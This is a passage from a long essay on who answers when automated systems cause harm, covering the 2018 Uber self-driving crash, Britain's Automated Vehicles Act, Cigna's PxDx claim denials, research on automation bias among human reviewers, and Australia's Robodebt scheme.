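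The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

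Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash.

Uber had made it easier for her to do this unnoticed. Its test cars carried two employees until the autumn of 2017, when Uber removed the second, partly to run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's. These infrequent checks still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations had those duties too.

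Arizona hadn't examined Uber's plans either. The state didn't require companies to apply to test a self-driving car with somebody inside, so no public official had authorized the system.

### One job

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing causes. It also criticised Arizona's oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability.

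The county attorney in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber before and passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and returned the case to Maricopa County. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020.

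She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), an Associated Press report. Her lawyers disputed part of the NTSB's account, saying the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out alone, but the prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only".

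### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) discusses this crash as an example of what she calls a "moral crumple zone", where the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation is protected.

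One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Two of them had done most of their flying in highly automated planes, where pilots spend more time monitoring than flying. French investigators described several causes, including the design of the plane's warnings, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish saw a similar shift in Tempe, where within days press coverage had begun to focus on the driver and the police chief was suggesting that Uber was probably not at fault.

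Vasquez is an awkward example of Elish's term because she could have braked at any time, which is more control than the term implies. She had also chosen to stream a show against the rules, so her distraction was not only the kind of lapse anyone might have on a dull shift. A driver who watched the road for hours and then missed a pedestrian would fit Elish's description much better.

Elish also describes a case where the operators largely escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Its operators couldn't tell that anything had gone wrong, and by the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A person with no control may therefore be safer from blame than a person with some. Vasquez had enough control for people to blame her, and she had also done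 something wrong.

But her fault doesn't show that she should carry most of the blame. Uber's plan depended on a person staying alert beside a machine that nearly always worked, and the NTSB notes that research consistently finds humans very bad at this. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber also knew that drivers used their phones, having caught 18 of them. People at Uber decided to remove the second employee and to run the car without the Volvo's brakes. Those decisions, which they had weeks or months to think about, contributed to Herzberg's death, as did Vasquez's failure to look up when a few seconds would have been enough.

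Elish's term therefore fits the outcome of the case better than it fits what Vasquez did. She was guilty of something, but she was also the only person who had to answer for the crash in a criminal court. Uber paid a settlement, and the governor suspended its tests in Arizona. Before it resumed testing elsewhere, it made changes that included restoring the second employee and keeping the Volvo's emergency braking on. It could have done both before the crash, although the braking would have required some engineering work. None of these consequences made an identified manager explain in court why Uber had not done so.

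Requiring a human to approve each decision the car made would not have helped, because no driver could approve every small movement of a car at 44 mph. Vasquez was on the loop, since the car kept driving whether or not she was watching. Uber needed either to check that she was paying attention or to use a car that could brake without her.

### What Britain's Act would change

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorize a car as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A car doesn't count as travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it or the road in order to intervene immediately. Uber's car would have failed this test because it was designed to rely on Vasquez to do that. In Britain, a safety driver in her position would still have the same liability as an ordinary driver.

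One authorization can cover every car of a type if the government's assessment applies equally to all of them. This is system-level authorization on a large scale. Several people or companies then have different duties.

Every authorisation names an "authorised self-driving entity", a company, usually the carmaker or the software developer, that is responsible for making sure the car continues to meet the self-driving test. The company must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job. If its cars drive badly, the government can fine it, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

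**The user in charge.** Some authorized cars will need a person on board who could take over but isn't driving. While the car drives itself, this person commits no offence if it speeds or goes through a red light. The immunity has limits:

- If the car asks the user to take over, it must allow enough time. Once that time runs out, the user answers as a driver, even if they have ignored the request.
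- The user keeps a driver's other duties, such as making sure the car is insured, and must be fit to drive.
- A user who relies on the immunity in a criminal trial has to prove that it applies, as the Act specifies. In practice they may need data recorded by the car, which the company may hold.

If a car travels with no user in charge, as a robotaxi does, a licensed operator must detect problems during the journey and respond to them. The authorised self-driving entity still answers for how the car drives.

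These rules would prohibit an alert as late as the one in Tempe, which sounded a fifth of a second before impact. They also make the job of the person in the seat clearer. A user in charge has to respond to the car's alerts but doesn't have to notice when it has misclassified a pedestrian.

The government can authorize a car sensibly only if the company is honest about it. The Act therefore makes it a crime for the authorised entity or the operator to give false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information it must provide. A more serious offence covers cases involving death or serious injury. These offences address a problem that Knight Capital's chief executive illustrated, which is that whoever approves a system is only as well informed as the reports they receive. However, they don't cover a company that fails to discover a danger.

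If an honest company's self-driving car kills someone, there may be nobody to convict of dangerous driving, because the user is immune and the software cannot stand trial. The company has to explain the failure to the regulator and correct it. Separately, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. That may be a better arrangement than prosecuting the person behind the wheel, but a bereaved family that wanted somebody punished would probably find it inadequate.

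### A law still mostly waiting to start

Most of this was not yet in effect in 2026. Only the Act's general provisions took effect when it passed in May 2024, and ministers set the start dates for the rest, according to its explanatory notes. In January 2026 the existing offence of tampering with a vehicle expanded to cover self-driving software, as Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* reports.

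The biggest step so far was a permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses, which took effect on 15 May 2026. A week later the government opened applications for a pilot, with the first passenger services expected before the end of the year. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), by the London law firm Simmons & Simmons, reported in late July that much of the wider framework still depended on further regulations. The government was also consulting until 9 September on the safety principles for deciding which cars pass the self-driving test. The draft requires these cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The authorization scheme and the user's immunity were therefore still only planned at that point.

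From 7 January 2027, companies will no longer be able to market a car to British users as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorized it as able to drive itself safely and legally. This matters for answerability because a driver who believes such an advertisement may stop watching a car that still needs supervision.

### The man thrown to the whale

The British Act names the responsible company in advance, whereas Islamic jurists more often start from the harm and work back to the person who caused it. Mufti Saeid Farhan takes this approach in a December 2025 article for Jordan's fatwa department, published on Aliftaa.jo. In his example, a company programs a self-driving car that kills someone, and the direct actor is a machine that imitates human decision-making.

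Farhan draws on two old examples. In the first, one man throws another from a height, and a second man cuts the victim in two with a sword as he falls. The swordsman is liable, because he is an accountable person and his act came last. In the second, a man throws somebody into deep water and a whale swallows the victim. The whale cannot be liable, so the thrower is. Farhan thinks a machine resembles the whale because neither has legal capacity.

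Farhan also cites a maxim that nobody owes compensation for harm an animal does unless a person caused it, for example by riding or frightening the animal. If jurists applied this maxim to a car that nobody was controlling, the victim's family might receive nothing. He avoids that result by relying on Article 256 of the Jordanian Civil Code, which requires anyone who harms another to pay for the damage, even if they lack discernment. He treats the machine as a mere tool when assigning compensation, and concludes that the operator or the programmer must pay. He is much less sure about punishment, which he thinks needs more legislation.

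The whale example works because only one person threw the victim, and he knew the water was dangerous. In Tempe, programmers wrote the one-second delay, managers removed the second employee, and Vasquez switched the system on and then failed to watch it. All of them helped to set the car going, but none acted on Herzberg as directly as the man who threw the victim. Omoola (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Tortious Liability*, lists six people who might be liable when a robot causes harm: its owner, its operator, its manufacturer, the person who wrote its code, the injured person and a third party. Farhan's phrase "the operator or the programmer" covers two of these but gives no way to choose between them, and "operator" could mean either Vasquez or Uber.

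The swordsman example doesn't settle the matter either. Like him, Vasquez was an accountable person who could affect the outcome after others had created the danger, but she failed to prevent the harm rather than inflicting it herself. She was more like a lifeguard who had agreed to watch the water and was looking at her phone when the whale came. The lifeguard is surely at fault, but that doesn't excuse the person who threw the victim in, or an employer who knew that lifeguards kept looking at their phones. Farhan's examples each end with one liable person, so they don't show how to divide responsibility among several.

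Jurists could divide the compensation, or follow Britain and designate in advance who pays. Farhan also asks who owes expiation (kaffara) when a self-driving car kills someone. In the Qur'an (4:92), a believer who kills another by mistake must free a slave or, if that is impossible, fast for two consecutive months. Uber could pay compensation but cannot fast, so if anybody owes expiation for such a death, jurists will have to decide which human it is.

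## Insurance claims refused in seconds, and experiments on human reviewers

Vasquez had only a few seconds to act because the car was moving. A health insurer deciding whether to pay for a blood test can take longer, because the patient has already had the test and the bill can wait. Yet doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported these figures in 2023 from internal documents it had reviewed with another outlet, The Capitol Forum.

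### How PxDx worked

Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings in 2010, worked with his team to list the tests and procedures that each illness justified. When a bill arrived, software compared the procedure code with the patient's diagnosis code. If they matched, Cigna paid. Otherwise, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to one of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors who review claims. According to former employees, the medical directors signed these refusals electronically in batches, without opening any patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, estimating that 50 claims took ten seconds.

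Before PxDx, a nurse and then a medical director normally reviewed a claim before Cigna refused it. Former executives said this could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small bills without checking them until PxDx lowered the cost of refusing them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Its officials estimated that Cigna would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test, although the officials also expected "a negative customer experience".

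Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of the refusals after a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. In a letter signed by a medical director, Cigna told him the test was not medically necessary, although it had confirmed the deficiency. The same medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At the average pace, refusing that many would take about 40 hours. She and two colleagues together refused at least 264,000.

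Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Van Terheyden could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. It said it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after the patient has had the treatment, so nobody goes without care. In a longer statement, Cigna says that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through PxDx, and that a doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. It also says that doctors in its network should not pass the unpaid bill on to the patient, and that the savings go to employers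 and other clients, not to its own profits. But Muney had told ProPublica that PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars" and increased the company's profits.

Cigna also insists that PxDx uses no AI or algorithm. Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but nothing in PxDx learns or predicts. A company can therefore reduce human review to a click without advanced technology.

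*ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, an article on the medical billing website RACmonitor, defends this kind of rule as routine. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, also specifies which diagnoses justify which tests. According to the article, the laboratory billed Cigna $1,126 for van Terheyden's blood tests, and Cigna refused only the vitamin D test.

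This defence has some force. Deciding which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test is a medical judgment, and people at Cigna made it when they wrote the list. Cigna could have openly presented PxDx as system-level authorization, in which qualified people approve the list and software applies it. If the 94 per cent figure also held in those two months of 2022, the software checked about 5 million claims and paid 4.7 million of them without human review, and nobody has complained about those payments. People seem to think an insurer owes them a human judgment only when it refuses to pay, which is a much narrower demand than human approval of every decision.

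### The lawsuits and the state laws

Policyholders who sued Cigna in California in July 2023 say their plans required a medical director to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because medical directors used the software.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected the argument in March 2025. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), he ruled that Cigna could not read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and Drozd found that the policyholders had adequately alleged a breach of that law too. He noted that, on their account, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the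 algorithm.

The ruling doesn't establish that Cigna broke the law. At that stage Drozd had to assume the policyholders' allegations were true, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six policyholders couldn't challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it hadn't used PxDx on their bills, and they had none to the contrary.

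The case is moving slowly. Only two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed to finish arguing over whether the plaintiffs may represent other policyholders in March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. Another group of policyholders is suing Cigna over PxDx in Connecticut. Both suits are against the company, so no individual has yet had to answer in court for designing the system or signing the refusals.

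Some states have since written stricter rules. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers from letting AI or other software refuse care as medically unnecessary. The physician or other professional who decides must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgment. Both laws impose per-decision oversight on refusals. They specify who must sign and what the reviewer must do, but they set no minimum time for the review.

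An insurer can also save money by reducing a payment instead of refusing the claim. In an August 2025 letter, the American Medical Association complained that Cigna appeared to be lowering its payments for some doctors' visits based on diagnosis codes and other billing information. The association opposed any automatic reduction without a complete review of the medical record (AMA (2025)).

### What review would have cost

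The table shows how long it would take to review 300,000 claims at different speeds. It assumes that a full-time reviewer works about 333 hours in two months.

| Time per claim | Total hours | Full-time reviewers needed for two months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | Less than one |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 15 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 75 |

Even a five-minute review would have been long enough to notice that van Terheyden's test had found a deficiency. Cigna, with 18 million members, could have hired 75 reviewers. At an assumed $200 an hour each, they would have cost $5 million over two months, or about $17 a claim. Cigna's estimate for the nerve test works out at a saving of about $135 per refusal, so the company would have kept most of that saving after paying for the review.

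A proper review might have cost much more. If the former executives were right that the old process cost a few hundred dollars per refusal, reviewing every small claim would have cost more than it saved. Muney called manual review an "administrative hassle" that would mean hiring many more medical directors.

These are arguments about cost. Cigna could have hired more staff to read its files, whereas no number of extra staff could approve a car's emergency braking in time. Cigna could also have gone on paying small claims without checking them. There were 300,000 refusals to review partly because PxDx had made refusing so cheap. An organisation that says it makes too many decisions for anyone to review may have created much of that volume itself.

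Another option, which takes less work, is to review only the refusals that patients contest. Cigna did offer appeals, but it expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal, which would be 15,000 appeals out of 300,000 refusals. Across American insurers, customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of the more than 49 million denials issued in 2021, according to PBS.

Those who do appeal often win. ProPublica reported that when a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents about PxDx, its chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about a fifth of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. That success rate can't be applied to all PxDx refusals, because those were a different kind of decision and people probably appeal when they have a strong case. A patient with a $350 bill may well pay it to avoid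 the trouble of appealing, so a right to human review on request mostly protects people who are unusually persistent.

### Doctors with time to listen

The second Cigna doctor who reviewed van Terheyden's case cited his records and still made a poor decision. More time therefore doesn't always lead to a good decision, and experiments on people who review a machine's output help explain why.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues published a trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The participants are described in the paper as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. They could replay each recording as often as they liked. The researchers told them that the system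 had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, and finally zero. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

The participants classified 81 per cent of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58 per cent in the last. Random guessing would give about 50 per cent. Half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's answer. Those first answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so these participants could still do the task but were giving up correct answers because the AI gave different ones.

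Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses started to fall before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96 per cent figure had led them to doubt themselves first.

This is automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues found an even stronger effect among radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

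| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Neither experiment reproduces ordinary clinical work. The participants in the heart-sound study had no patient in front of them, and real systems seldom go from 90 per cent accuracy to zero in 40 cases. Nearly a third of the later suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong, which is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate. But a doctor on a ward has less time and more distractions, so real reviewers could do worse than the participants did.

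Reviewers did catch errors in both experiments. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was wrong about every recording, and participants rejected more than half of its answers. When the AI was right 50 or 60 per cent of the time, participants using it did better than the AI alone. The very experienced radiologists resisted nearly half of the wrong suggestions. Human review was therefore useful, but reviewers missed too many errors for their approval to count as proof that a decision was correct.

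When the AI worked well, the humans made the results worse. In the first block of heart sounds they were right 81 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for the software alone. Doctors can also ignore good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Working alone, they misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent of the severe cases. Help from an AI system that had flagged every severe case reduced that error rate only slightly, and most of the errors that persisted involved a less obvious form of the disease. A reviewer has to know when to overrule the software and when to defer to it, and may be good at one but not the other.

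### Explanations and attention

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on whether reviewers do better when the software explains its recommendations. The researchers came from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. They had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage proposals in a global health competition. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject the proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

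Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators who had AI help were 19 per cent more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Both groups with AI help did better than the people who worked alone, so following the software was often sensible. But the explanations made evaluators rely on the software more, and evaluators were persuaded by explanations that seemed convincing and consistent. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that evaluators turned down promising proposals an expert panel had favoured.

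Another large experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026), found a similar problem. Narrative explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, whether the predictions were right or wrong, but did not make their decisions meaningfully more accurate than showing them the prediction alone. A fluent explanation might have made a hurried doctor more comfortable signing the refusal of van Terheyden's claim.

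Reviewers also have less reason to pay attention as the software improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people make less effort as the AI gets better, so they can get worse results working with a very good system than with a weaker one. He tested the model on 181 professional recruiters reviewing 44 résumés. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* that motivating people to oversee a system properly becomes more expensive as the system becomes more reliable. If software makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who approves everything will look almost perfect. People who approve an AI agent's requests all day have the same problem.

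### Four remedies

The heart-sound trial tested the most obvious remedy, making reviewers form a view before they see the AI's. In the last block, participants who had answered first got 52 per cent right, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. This gives no sign of a benefit, but with only 24 people in each group, it isn't good evidence that answering first does harm.

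The first answers could still be useful if somebody else looked at them. In the last block, any participant whose first answer was right disagreed with the AI. A hospital that compared first answers with the software's would have seen disagreements rise sharply, even though most participants noticed nothing. Independent judgment may work better as a warning to whoever supervises the system than as a check that each reviewer carries out alone.

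Planted errors would deal more directly with inattention. An insurer could slip claims it knew were valid into a batch of refusals and count how many the reviewer approved. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The test needs few cases to expose a reviewer who isn't looking, because someone who usually catches half of all errors has less than one chance in a thousand of missing ten in a row. It would also let the insurer reward careful reviewers, since real errors are too rare to use for that. But an organisation can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. The hospital, for example, wouldn't test whether reviewers notice its software ranking patients with incomplete records too low unless someone already suspected that problem.

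With sampling, reviewers examine a few cases properly instead of reviewing every one. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours signing 300,000 refusals. In that time, they could have spent five minutes on each of 1,200 randomly chosen claims, enough to estimate the share of wrong refusals to within about three percentage points, assuming they judged those claims correctly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats auditing after the fact as one of three main practices for overseeing AI agents.

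Sampling helps the people outside the sample only if somebody acts on the result. If a tenth of the refusals were wrong, 30,000 patients would have lost money they were owed, and the sample would have found about 120 of them. To help the rest, Cigna would have had to correct the list and reopen the other claims. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army sampled Lavender's names and went ahead despite the errors it found. An organisation therefore needs to set, in advance, an error rate above which it will stop using the system.

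The fourth remedy is to send people only the cases in which the software's decision is uncertain. If a tenth of Cigna's refusals had been uncertain, eight reviewers could have spent five minutes on each of those. This wouldn't have worked for PxDx, which only checked whether two codes matched and had no measure of uncertainty. Software that learns can often estimate how likely it is to be wrong, but the estimate may be too low, particularly after an unnoticed malfunction. An organisation using this method would still need people to check a sample of the other decisions.

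None of the experiments above tested planted errors, sampling or selective referral, so the case for these remedies rests on reasoning and arithmetic. Schlicker and colleagues do suggest showing doctors how uncertain the system is. They also argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed to spot a malfunction than a doctor under time pressure, because they can track a system's results across many patients. In their most useful form, all but the last of the remedies also produce information for someone who supervises the whole system. They make the review of each decision depend on that supervisor, who has to find out whether the reviewers are any good.

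### What the signature was worth

A signature on a refusal shows that a named person had the authority to refuse and used it, but it is weak evidence of what that person knew. If the former employees' account is right, the doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter could know that two codes didn't match, but not why his own doctor had ordered the test, because she hadn't opened the file that gave the reason. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims marked for refusal didn't even include the patient's race and gender.

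Giving the signer more information might not be enough, because people sometimes prefer not to know. Rand (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, even though the explanation might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating. They were most likely to skip it when their own bonuses depended on repayment.

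But a doctor who clears 50 claims in ten seconds knows she hasn't judged them, whereas Knight's chief executive believed what he was certifying. She should answer for letting patients think a doctor had considered their cases. The people who built a process that depended on such signatures, and those who approved it, bear more of the responsibility. A former official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that his team thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that Cigna's legal department had cleared it.

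Oversight of this kind can be worse than none. The doctor's signature corrected no errors, and it made an automatic refusal look like a doctor's opinion, which may have discouraged patients from appealing. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, has similarly argued that rules requiring human oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable.

The lawsuit provides the best argument for requiring human review. The policyholders could accuse Cigna of breaking a promise because its plans required a medical director's decision. If the plans had said that software would decide, they could not have made that argument. A requirement for human review can therefore be worth having even when a company ignores it, provided that somebody can enforce it. Until a court does, patients would be better off with a letter saying that software refused the claim and no doctor read the file, since more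 than 5 per cent of them might then appeal.

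## Australia's automated welfare debts and who answered for them

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, now known as Robodebt, to claim money back from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments, many of whom owed nothing. Cigna had at least kept a doctor's signature on refusals that no doctor had considered, while Robodebt mostly ran without human sign-off. The former judge Catherine Holmes later led a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, into the scheme. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

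Many people were formally answerable for the scheme. Ministers took the proposal to a Cabinet committee, which approved it, and senior officials in two departments were in charge of it. If making senior people answerable for a system can replace reviewing individual cases, it should have worked here.

### A year's pay divided by 26

Australia pays welfare benefits by the fortnight, and by law the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Employers could report a worker's pay to the tax office as one figure for the whole year. Robodebt divided that figure evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

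Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefit. (All sums here are in Australian dollars.) She has no work in the second half, so she claims $500 a fortnight and correctly reports no earnings. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. In this simplified example, she loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above $100 in a fortnight.

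| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | None claimed | $50 |

She owes nothing, but on the averaged figures she was overpaid $450 in each of the last 13 fortnights, a total of $5,850. Robodebt also added a 10 per cent penalty, officially a "recovery fee", which would bring her debt to $6,435.

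Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University analysed government data and found that almost no recipient with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

Robodebt did not use machine learning. Like Cigna's PxDx, it applied a fixed rule. Anyone with a calculator could have reproduced the central sum, and a minister or lawyer who heard about the averaging could have understood it in five minutes. That makes Robodebt more useful as a test, because nobody could blame an opaque model.

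### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare service Centrelink, had for years compared tax records with recipients' declarations and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year its compliance officers took the roughly 20,000 files most likely to reveal an overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give more detail.

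Under Robodebt the department sent the recipient a letter instead, with instructions to go online and explain the mismatch. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't supply details that the system accepted, the system averaged the income and raised a debt. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week. The government planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years alone, which would have taken the compliance officers 43 years at their old pace.

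The burden of proof therefore moved to the recipient, who might have to document earnings from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months, and some employers had since gone out of business. Some letters went to addresses that people had left long ago. To push people online, staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters.

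Honest answers could also produce a debt. If the casual worker logged on and truthfully confirmed that she had earned $26,000 that year, the system could treat her answer as agreement and average that income.

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had dealt with. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, lost $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, even though she had agreed to a repayment plan. The loss left her unable to afford medical care for her daughter, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them.

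### Five years of warnings

The first legal warning came in late 2014, before Robodebt existed. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law and policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the plan would need a change in the law. He signed a document agreeing that they should work on one.

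By early March the proposal for Cabinet said no new legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging, and it said the way officials assessed income would not change. The Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into Robodebt in early 2017 after weeks of bad press. Social Services gave him a new in-house legal opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort". When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to address the concerns raised in it. In April he reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

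Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several of its members cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove that a debt existed. Human Services should have either stopped averaging or, if it thought the decisions were wrong, referred them to Social Services to consider an appeal to the tribunal's higher level. Instead, it corrected each case it lost and kept using averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions.

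In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Nobody asked for a final version or acted on the draft.

In 2019, two recipients forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful by going to the Federal Court. In the first case, Masterton, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But government lawyers had also suggested seeking advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government then conceded the second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough. On 19 November 2019, the government said it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

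### Refunds from the public, findings against individuals

The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts worth $1.751 billion. It settled a class action in November 2020. InQld's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023) values that settlement at $1.2 billion. A further settlement in 2025 provided $475 million for about 125,000 people, who were due to receive it before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

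Knight Capital lost its own money when its router failed, but taxpayers funded the Robodebt payments, so those payments gave the officials and ministers responsible no personal reason to be more careful.

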